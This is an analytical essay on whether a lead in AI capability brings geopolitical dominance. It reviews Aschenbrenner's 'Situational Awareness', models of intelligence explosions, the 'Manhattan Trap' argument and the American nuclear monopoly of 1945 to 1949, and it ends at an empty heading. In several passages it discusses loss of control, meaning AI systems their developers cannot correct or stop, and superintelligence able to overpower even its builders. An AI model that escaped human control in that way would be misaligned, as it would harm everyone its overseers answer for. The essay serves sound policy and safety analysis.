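# Is the race to build the most capable AI a race to dominance, and should capability supremacy be the goal?

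## What it would mean to win the AI race

The "AI race" is the competition to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Most people who use the phrase mean the rivalry between the United States and China, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also race one another. Politicians see the stakes as high. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for human-level AI. By September 2026 President Trump was proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as evidence of how firmly the race narrative has taken hold in the US.

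Slogans of that kind combine two questions. The first is the factual question of whether having the most capable AI allows a country or company to dominate its rivals, in the sense of imposing its will on them when they resist. The second is whether being ahead should be the main objective. A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other.

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A capability lead is how far one actor's best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, measured in months or test scores. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Experts disagree about how near either is. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade, while a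 few maintain that it has already arrived. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration of progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

### Four meanings of winning

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean having the best model, the largest market share, the strongest military, or an advantage so large that nobody can resist whoever holds it.

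Most news coverage tracks who has the best model. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), the defence analysts Kahl and Mitre count the race to build it as only one of five between the US and China. Three others are about putting AI to use in national security agencies, in the economy and in the technical infrastructure that the rest of the world buys. The last is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. On their account, the US could build the best model and still lose the wider contest.

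White House advisers have preferred to talk about market share. Sriram Krishnan, the administration's senior policy adviser for AI, said that the race is about getting most of the world onto American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). His colleague David Sacks, quoted by Kahl and Mitre, said that if 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning.

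A government's choice among these goals matters because they can lead to opposite policies. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called selling American chips to China self-defeating because the chips help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Scott Alexander's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that sales of one advanced chip then under discussion would cut the American advantage in computing power from between ten and thirty times to about two times. Chip sales that raise American market share might therefore also shrink the American capability lead.

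Military superiority is a further step. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) gave its AI strategy the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy cites Executive Order 14179, in which Trump made it US policy to sustain and enhance "global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance", which could mean any of the four. But a country with a superior military doesn't always get its way. American forces are far stronger than North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter them.

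In its strongest sense, winning the AI race would mean gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The advantage is relative to what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the term reached Washington policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly.

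Arguments about the race often start with one of these meanings and end with another. For example, *Tokenpolitik*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), claims that the great power best at generating tokens, the units of text that AI models process, will sit at the "commanding heights of a new international system". That may turn out to be true, but a count of tokens measures output, and the claim that output leads to power over other states needs a separate argument. Sacks was more careful. He wrote in August 2025 that five American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that the fear of one model dominating all others now looked far-fetched, though he added that this could change.

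### Technologies without a winner

The history of technology is a reason to doubt that being first brings power over others, as Alexander argued in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). The argument applies if AI is a normal transformative technology, about as important as electricity, cars or computers. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Benz and Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota matters just as much today. Computers improved in many small steps from Babbage onwards, and the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan.

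He allows exceptions. Some military technologies have mattered during wars, above all nuclear weapons, perhaps radar, and briefly the machines that broke the German Enigma cipher. A country without stealth bombers has slightly worse planes, but a country without nuclear weapons has nothing that can do half the job. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because being two years behind means having somewhat worse AI rather than none. A lead would matter far more in a "fast takeoff", an intelligence explosion so quick that a six-month lead becomes a lead of centuries overnight. It would also matter who got there first if one developer worked out how to align AI, meaning how to make it reliably act as its designers intend, and others didn't care to. In that case, one would want the careful developer to win.

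Alexander is mainly criticizing people who dismiss the danger of AI because they see it as just another technology, but refuse any delay because they see the race as vital. The loser of a race for an ordinary technology can buy, copy or steal it later, so the race is vital only if AI is more than that, in which case the danger is real too.

The argument works well against the idea that the inventor wins, but less well against the idea that technology shifts power at all. Britain's head start in steam and factory production supported a century of naval and imperial strength, although that lead lay in using machines across a whole economy rather than in owning the single best engine. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's chapter, one commenter raised the harsher precedent of Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with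 a few hundred men. Others replied that disease, hostages and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Either way, a few months of work could not have closed the technological gap.

A narrower doubt has since become common, about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The word "race" suggests a finish line, a loser, and a winner with a decisive edge. Sam Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questioned the metaphor in *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* (2026), drawing on the China analyst Dan Wang. In his *2025 letter*, Wang (2025) is sceptical "only of the decisive strategic advantage", not of AI itself. Chinese developers were behind the American ones when he wrote, but not by years, and he expects they could follow closely if an American company reached superintelligence. Unless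 superintelligence gave the US a decisive advantage at once, the US might lose its monopoly on it, as it did with the atomic bomb.

Roggeveen, unlike Wang, distinguishes the Second World War, when getting the bomb first mattered enormously, from the Cold War, when it is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference. He therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and on whether the US and China are in an existential struggle or a long contest for advantage. Building better models won't settle the second question, because it has nothing to do with AI.

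### Five premises between a lead and dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing too. The assumption about sole control bundles together several claims that could fail separately. Taken apart, the inference from a capability lead to dominance, and on to the need to race, rests on five premises:

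1. The lead lasts or widens.
2. The leader turns it into economic and military power.
3. That power overcomes a rival's defences, nuclear weapons included.
4. The leader controls its own AI system.
5. The rival is racing for the same prize.

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast knowledge spreads to competitors and how fast the leader moves. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) emphasize the spread of knowledge. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and said little about its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have held for decades. Those leads depend on factories, capital and tacit know-how, which nobody can get from a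 published paper.

An intelligence explosion would matter to the race because the faster capability grows, the more a given head start is worth. If two projects follow the same growth curve six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower at any given moment. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Grace reports Bostrom's argument that a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will eventually limit the pace, and that rivals catch up once their own systems start improving themselves too. If they are right, the leader would have to use its advantage before rivals caught up.

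Turning a lead into power is a separate problem. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a dissent that Grace published alongside her summary, calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. His budget figure is now out of date. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and by the same calculation a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise. Grace's own objection, which has held up better, is that AI could become more productive than all of humanity without making anyone dominant, because different people and organisations would control different copies of it.

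Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it brought a leap in military capability too sudden for rivals to match and also undermined their ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Undermining that ability would mean finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nobody can test this in advance. Even if unjustified, the fear of a disarming strike might make a state quicker to launch its own weapons in a crisis.

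Katzke and Futerman point out that the sudden leap in capability that would make a lead decisive is also the scenario in which the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest. Alexander adds that developers who go overnight from a slightly superhuman system to a vastly more powerful one have had no chance to debug anything in between. Neither point proves that a fast takeoff would end badly, but advocates of racing can't consistently assume a very fast takeoff when arguing how much the winner would gain and a manageable one when arguing that racing is safe.

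The claim that a rival is racing gives the leader a reason to hurry. It adds nothing to the leader's power, because a leader could in principle dominate a country that never raced. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival's choice can change, because when one country races, the other has a reason to start.

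### Whether winning is worth wanting

Even if all five premises hold, dominance could still be the wrong aim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim also requires that this nation's victory be better for the world. Winning might also harm the nation's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower foreign states would give the few people who control it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

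In the 2023 essay, Alexander had trouble caring who won, because he thought a superintelligence under anyone's control would create such abundance that today's quarrels would become pointless, provided the person in charge was not a sadist. He admitted that this was a big proviso. By 2025 he was writing that people who worry about AI safety do want to beat China, because they take superintelligence seriously and don't want dictators to have it. The later position seems sounder, since the earlier one depends entirely on the character of whoever is in charge.

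Even if no lead ever becomes decisive, being ahead may still be worthwhile. Although Arbel and Tokson reject the race metaphor outright, they call an American lead "worth having", as it is in any other globally competitive industry. But they deny that it justifies abandoning the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs or power plants. Katzke and Futerman likewise hold that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

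Leopold Aschenbrenner asserted nearly the whole chain of claims in a 2024 essay. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview are evidence on how long a lead lasts and what advantage it gives. The American and Chinese national plans are evidence on whether the two countries want the same thing. The formal models, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the US–China talks are evidence on the risks of racing and whether restraint can work.

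## Aschenbrenner's argument that the first to superintelligence dominates

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company considered it a leak when he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gave him a financial interest in others believing that AGI was near, although this doesn't make his argument wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote him as capturing the essence of the case for racing and mention reports that he influenced US policy circles.

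Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that current trends lead to automated AI researchers, that these researchers quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence produces weapons no rival can resist.

### From trend lines to military superiority

Aschenbrenner starts with what he calls effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each roughly tripling every year. Between 2019 and 2023, this growth had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027 and to bring a second jump in capability of the same size.

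Compounded over four years, the two trends alone give only a 10,000-fold increase. A 100,000-fold increase would require companies to build data centres faster than the trend, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible because of rumours about a cluster costing more than $100 billion. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious limitations, for example by giving a chatbot tools. He concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

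The next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes what happens once AI systems can do AI research. AI companies would by then have tens of millions of advanced chips. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, those chips could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million researchers, and soon at ten to a hundred times human speed. A leading company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress only tenfold, which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

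He discusses several things that could prevent this, and he considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important. His friend James Bradbury had asked him why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier models. Bradbury's own answer was that they lack computing power, in which case adding millions of automated researchers might not help much either. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and didn't know what the companies knew. He added that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad ideas. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding this waste could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the intuitions of a few people rather than on measurements.

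The last tenth of a researcher's job might also be hard to automate. Aschenbrenner therefore gave a slower schedule, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by at least three times in 2027–28 and by at least ten times in 2028–29.

Superintelligent systems would then move on to robotics and the rest of science. Aschenbrenner expected them to make a century of technological progress in less than a decade and thought economic growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. Military superiority would follow from better weapons and robot factories able to build them in enormous numbers.

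### The Gulf War comparison

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a lead in military technology matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a 20- to 30-year technological lead in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. If superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

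The comparison supports the claim that a generation's lead in weapons can settle a conventional war. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them. A country that has just developed superintelligence would still need to test its new designs, manufacture the weapons and get them to its forces. Aschenbrenner accepts that robotics might take a few extra years.

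Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence of whether a technological lead would overcome them. Aschenbrenner argues separately that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. All of this is conjecture about weapons nobody has built, and most of it would require a great deal of industrial capacity.

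Aschenbrenner goes further and says that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He relies on weapons that need fewer factories, such as superhuman hacking, smaller drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, and new biological weapons. This version is much harder to believe when the rival has nuclear weapons. Even a brilliant hacking campaign would have to disable nearly every submarine and launcher, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities.

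### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner also wants the US to have a lead so that it has time to work on safety. He thinks that controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and that developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to work on it. A two-year lead would give the US room for such a pause, whereas a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". Pausing for six months would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

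Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty with China "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead would be decisive, each side would be tempted to secretly race ahead. He prefers that the US negotiate once it is clearly going to win. The US would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

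A lead allows time for safety work, but taking that time uses up the lead. A leader who believes that months decide the fate of the world therefore has a powerful reason not to slow down. Making caution likely would take some other commitment, such as a law or a company rule that requires a pause at a given level of capability.

Aschenbrenner didn't think the US lead was secure. In the previous decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the US has in total, so it might be able to build larger data centres. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms or the trained models from American companies. He expected the US to lose its advantage unless the companies improved their security very soon.

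### How the forecast has fared

As of late 2026, AI has changed how companies do AI research, but it hasn't replaced the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent survey. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

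These are the company's own figures, and they measure AI's share of the work rather than the speed of progress. If AI writes four-fifths of the code but people still need weeks to decide which experiments to run, progress may be only slightly faster. Chan and colleagues also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. In some of their tentative extrapolations, AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

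Aschenbrenner's original date of 2027 for an automated researcher now looks somewhat early. His slower schedule has held up better, at least in describing 2026 systems that can do much of an engineer's work but have blind spots. Dubach checked the dated predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner did not expect a government to allow the commercial deals and looser export controls that have since occurred once it took AGI seriously.

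### Whether AI progress feeds itself

People who disagree about whether AI has started to improve itself often mean different things by self-improvement. Two of the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) make this complaint in a note published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term recursive self-improvement for any feedback from AI into AI research, even when people still do nearly all the work. In that sense it has clearly begun. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Aschenbrenner's argument depends on something in between, which is feedback strong enough to make progress about ten times faster.

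Whether the feedback is that strong depends on two opposing effects. Better AI gives a company more and better automated researchers, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Economists compare these effects using the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the gains in automated research, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

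Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Aschenbrenner's rough figures imply an r of about 2, since he assumed that a tenfold increase in research effort would produce a hundredfold gain in algorithms. If r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation.

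That condition is highly uncertain, because the estimates come from limited data about human researchers and nobody has observed a fully automated AI company. The chip shortage that worried Bradbury is also still unresolved. The available data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if researchers need ever larger experiments as frontier models grow, but that it might if they can learn what they need from small ones.

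Time is another limit, and it greatly affects the value of a lead. Many models of an intelligence explosion describe capability, A, with the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant and t is time. When p is greater than 1, capability climbs towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this equation treats the feedback as continuous, although in practice a company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help build the next one. He calls the time for one round the generation time.

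If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity by that date, however large each improvement is. It could do so only if the rounds kept getting shorter quickly enough. In a toy model from the 1980s by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of real rounds could shrink towards zero like this.

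Ord rules out only the most extreme kind of growth. On his account, capability could still grow faster than exponentially for a while. He also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Sceptics expect much less acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved towards expecting faster progress. According to the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". On present evidence, a tenfold acceleration is a serious possibility,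 but nobody has yet observed one.

### What a four-month lead would buy

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's progress becomes ten times faster once it crosses a certain threshold, and that the leader crosses it four months before a follower. By the time the follower crosses, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace.

If the follower's progress also becomes ten times faster, the gap in capability stays at 40 months of progress at the old pace, but the follower still reaches each level of capability four months after the leader. The acceleration makes the leader's advantage much larger without making it last longer. Whether the leader can dominate depends on what it can build and use in those four months.

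The result changes if the follower accelerates less, perhaps because it has fewer chips. Suppose its progress becomes only five times faster. Twelve months after crossing the threshold, the leader has made 120 months of progress at the old pace. The follower reaches that level in month 28, so its delay has grown from four months to 16. A large advantage in computing power could therefore help the leader more than its original head start.

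Assuming a sudden tenfold jump also overstates the leader's advantage. Chan and colleagues describe a gradual acceleration that takes about 18 months to reach that speed. If the pace follows the smooth curve that a constant r above 1 produces, the leader has gained only about four and a half months' worth of progress at the old pace when the follower crosses the threshold. By the time the leader is moving ten times faster, its four-month lead is worth about 22 months of progress at the old pace. That is a big gap, but the follower has had more than a year to notice the acceleration and respond.

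Ord's generation time leads to a similar conclusion. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. If each round of improvement required a new run, the leader would complete only one round in four months, compared with eight if each round took two weeks. Companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, so the leader could complete more than one round even today.

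Four months might be enough to find and exploit weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, because software can be copied and used immediately. But it is much too short to build a missile defence that stops every warhead, at least with anything like today's factories. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires either that software alone can defeat a nuclear power or that robots will vastly speed up factory production before the follower catches up.

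### Objections to a decisive lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. Perhaps there is no such level, and an actor at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not a rival at level 29.

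A defender can reply that an intelligence explosion would put a rival 15 levels behind. If each level takes about three months at the old pace, the 40-month gap in the example is about 13 levels. But this reply works only while the gap lasts. The follower reaches level 30 four months later, and by then the leader must have used its advantage to stop the follower or move beyond its reach.

Catching up may also be easier than leading. A follower can learn from a release which approaches work, as DeepSeek did after o1, and can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). The leader could limit this by keeping its best model to itself, since a rival can't distil a model that it can't query. Companies already use new systems internally before they release them. But a secret model earns no money from customers, so a private company could keep this up only with great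 wealth or government support. Secrecy also wouldn't stop a rival from finding the same ideas independently.

Theft is a more direct way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, but stopping the most capable state-backed attackers would take level five, which companies can't reach with a few months of quick fixes. Stealing a model could erase a four-month lead overnight if the thief had the chips and skills to run and improve it.

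Aschenbrenner would agree with almost all of this, which is why he wanted American companies to lock down their research. His defenders can add that AI might help secure the companies' systems, and that export controls might leave a thief without enough chips to make good use of a stolen model. These replies are reasonable, but they concern policies that somebody would have to carry out, so being first wouldn't be enough by itself.

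The last objection applies even if the leader gets very far ahead. Like Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, and a leader that can't control its AI has no advantage to use. Aschenbrenner's answer is the safety pause, but that only works if the lead is longer than the pause. A four-month lead would not be enough for a six-month pause.

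Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider their objections conclusive, and they leave room for fast algorithmic progress to produce a substantial lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's central claim but use it to argue against racing. They assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue, a country that races faces three dangers in turn: a war before it finishes, the loss of control over what it has built, and the collapse of its own democracy.

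A government that expects its rival's project to cancel out its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack before the project is complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The leader might hide the project, but this is probably impossible if it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might believe it can win, which means the race is close and the leader may lose it.

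A defender of racing can reply that an attack on American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, so a rival would probably hold back. Katzke and Futerman accept that retaliation would be a grave threat, but they think a desperate government might gamble on a limited strike or a cyberattack. The two sides disagree about how desperate the rival would be. An advocate who says losing the race would end a nation's freedom can't easily assume that the other nation would accept losing calmly. The rival might also turn to sabotage short of war, and some strategists want to build a system of deterrence around that possibility.

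If a system could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, it could also defeat those of the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Defenders of the argument reply that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful developer should get there first. This is a good reason to prefer a careful winner, but it supports racing only if the developer stays careful while it races. The reply also assumes that the rival can't be persuaded to stop.

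Superintelligence would endanger democracy by giving its controllers so much power at home, and a hurried, secret project would increase the danger by leaving the public little say in how the system was run. Aschenbrenner himself writes in *Situational Awareness* that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government. His defenders can reply that a democracy with superintelligence may keep its freedoms, whereas a dictatorship almost certainly won't grant any. They can also propose safeguards, such as dividing control among several institutions, but these would have to be in place before the system was, and a race leaves less time to design them.

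A more general reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a government doesn't have to be certain that superintelligence would be decisive. It might race as insurance, even if it thought the chance was only one in ten. But a rival that made the same estimate would also have some reason to attack, so a lower estimate weakens the case for racing as well as reducing the risk of war. It does less to reduce the risk of losing control, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe at home even if it could never disarm a nuclear power abroad.

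## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States once came close to the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner describes, which nobody has yet held. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. No other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. If sole possession of a supreme weapon brings dominance, the US should have been dominant during these four years, especially as it also had by far the world's largest economy.

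The bomb helped to defeat Japan, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed to the surrender. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and could not hit back at American cities, which made it a much easier opponent than the Soviet Union.

### Few bombs and few ways to use them

For most of the monopoly, the US had very few bombs. The official totals come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*:

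| Year | Nuclear weapons | Combined explosive power (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher totals, from 6 weapons in 1945 to 235 in 1949. In both counts, most of the growth came in the last two years.

Even these numbers overstate what the US could have done in a war. In mid-1948 a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and only about thirty bombers could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western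 Europe.

The American stockpile reached 1,169 weapons in 1953 and 22,229 in 1961, so the US had enough bombs to destroy the Soviet Union only after the Soviet Union had bombs too. An AI leader would face a similar delay with any weapon that has to be manufactured.

### What Washington could not compel

During the monopoly, the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe. The strongest candidate for a success of the American bomb in these years is Iran, where Soviet troops withdrew from the north in May 1946 under diplomatic pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

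The clearest test of the monopoly came in Berlin. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the city's western sectors, where about two million people lived. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The US and Britain supplied the western sectors by air for nearly eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

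The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes. Nobody can prove this, because he also had good reasons to avoid a conventional war with the US. But the monopoly didn't prevent the blockade, and it was the airlift that defeated it. A threat to destroy Moscow over blocked roads to Berlin was hard to believe. The Soviet Union could also have retaliated without nuclear weapons, by sending its army into Western Europe.

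Some people wanted the US to use its advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the US were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany, and raze their cities if they refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also favoured threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

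Truman's government didn't follow this advice. It had too few bombs to be sure of winning, and Western Europe would have suffered if it had tried. Many officials also thought it wrong for a democracy to start such a war. They believed they had time, because American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Advocates of preventive war were right that a temporary lead has to be used before it ends, but in 1948 using it would have meant killing millions of people who had not attacked the US. A government unwilling to do this can have a monopoly without dominance. An AI leader might have gentler options, such as disabling a rival's computers, but it would still have to attack first.

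### How the lead ended

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his personal papers. Soviet scientists already knew a great deal about the American design because Klaus Fuchs, Ted Hall and David Greenglass had passed on secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

*Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, a chapter in a history of the American weapons programme, blames the leaks on poor security more than on Soviet skill. Los Alamos grew too fast for proper background checks, and the US accepted British clearances for British scientists, including Fuchs. To speed up the work, the laboratory held weekly meetings on every aspect of the design, so even Hall, who was 19, and Greenglass, a machinist, could get a fairly complete picture of it. AI companies face the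 same choice between letting researchers talk freely and keeping secrets.

The chapter reports a general belief that the thefts saved the Soviet Union three to five years, but notes that nobody in the US knows for sure. Some historians put the saving at only one or two years, because finding enough uranium held the programme back more than the design did. Either way, espionage shortened the monopoly but was not the reason it ended. The Soviets still had to build reactors and make plutonium after stealing a bomb design, whereas a stolen AI model is a finished product.

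The American lead in hydrogen bombs lasted nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, compared with just over four years for the atomic bomb. The US tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of more limited design that got part of its power from fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, the kind that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, in November 1955.

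The nuclear historian Robert Norris found the same pattern in later weapons. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), he says the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, including smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy. The US could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it, and each Soviet success gave the US a reason to look for the next improvement.

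### The Baruch Plan

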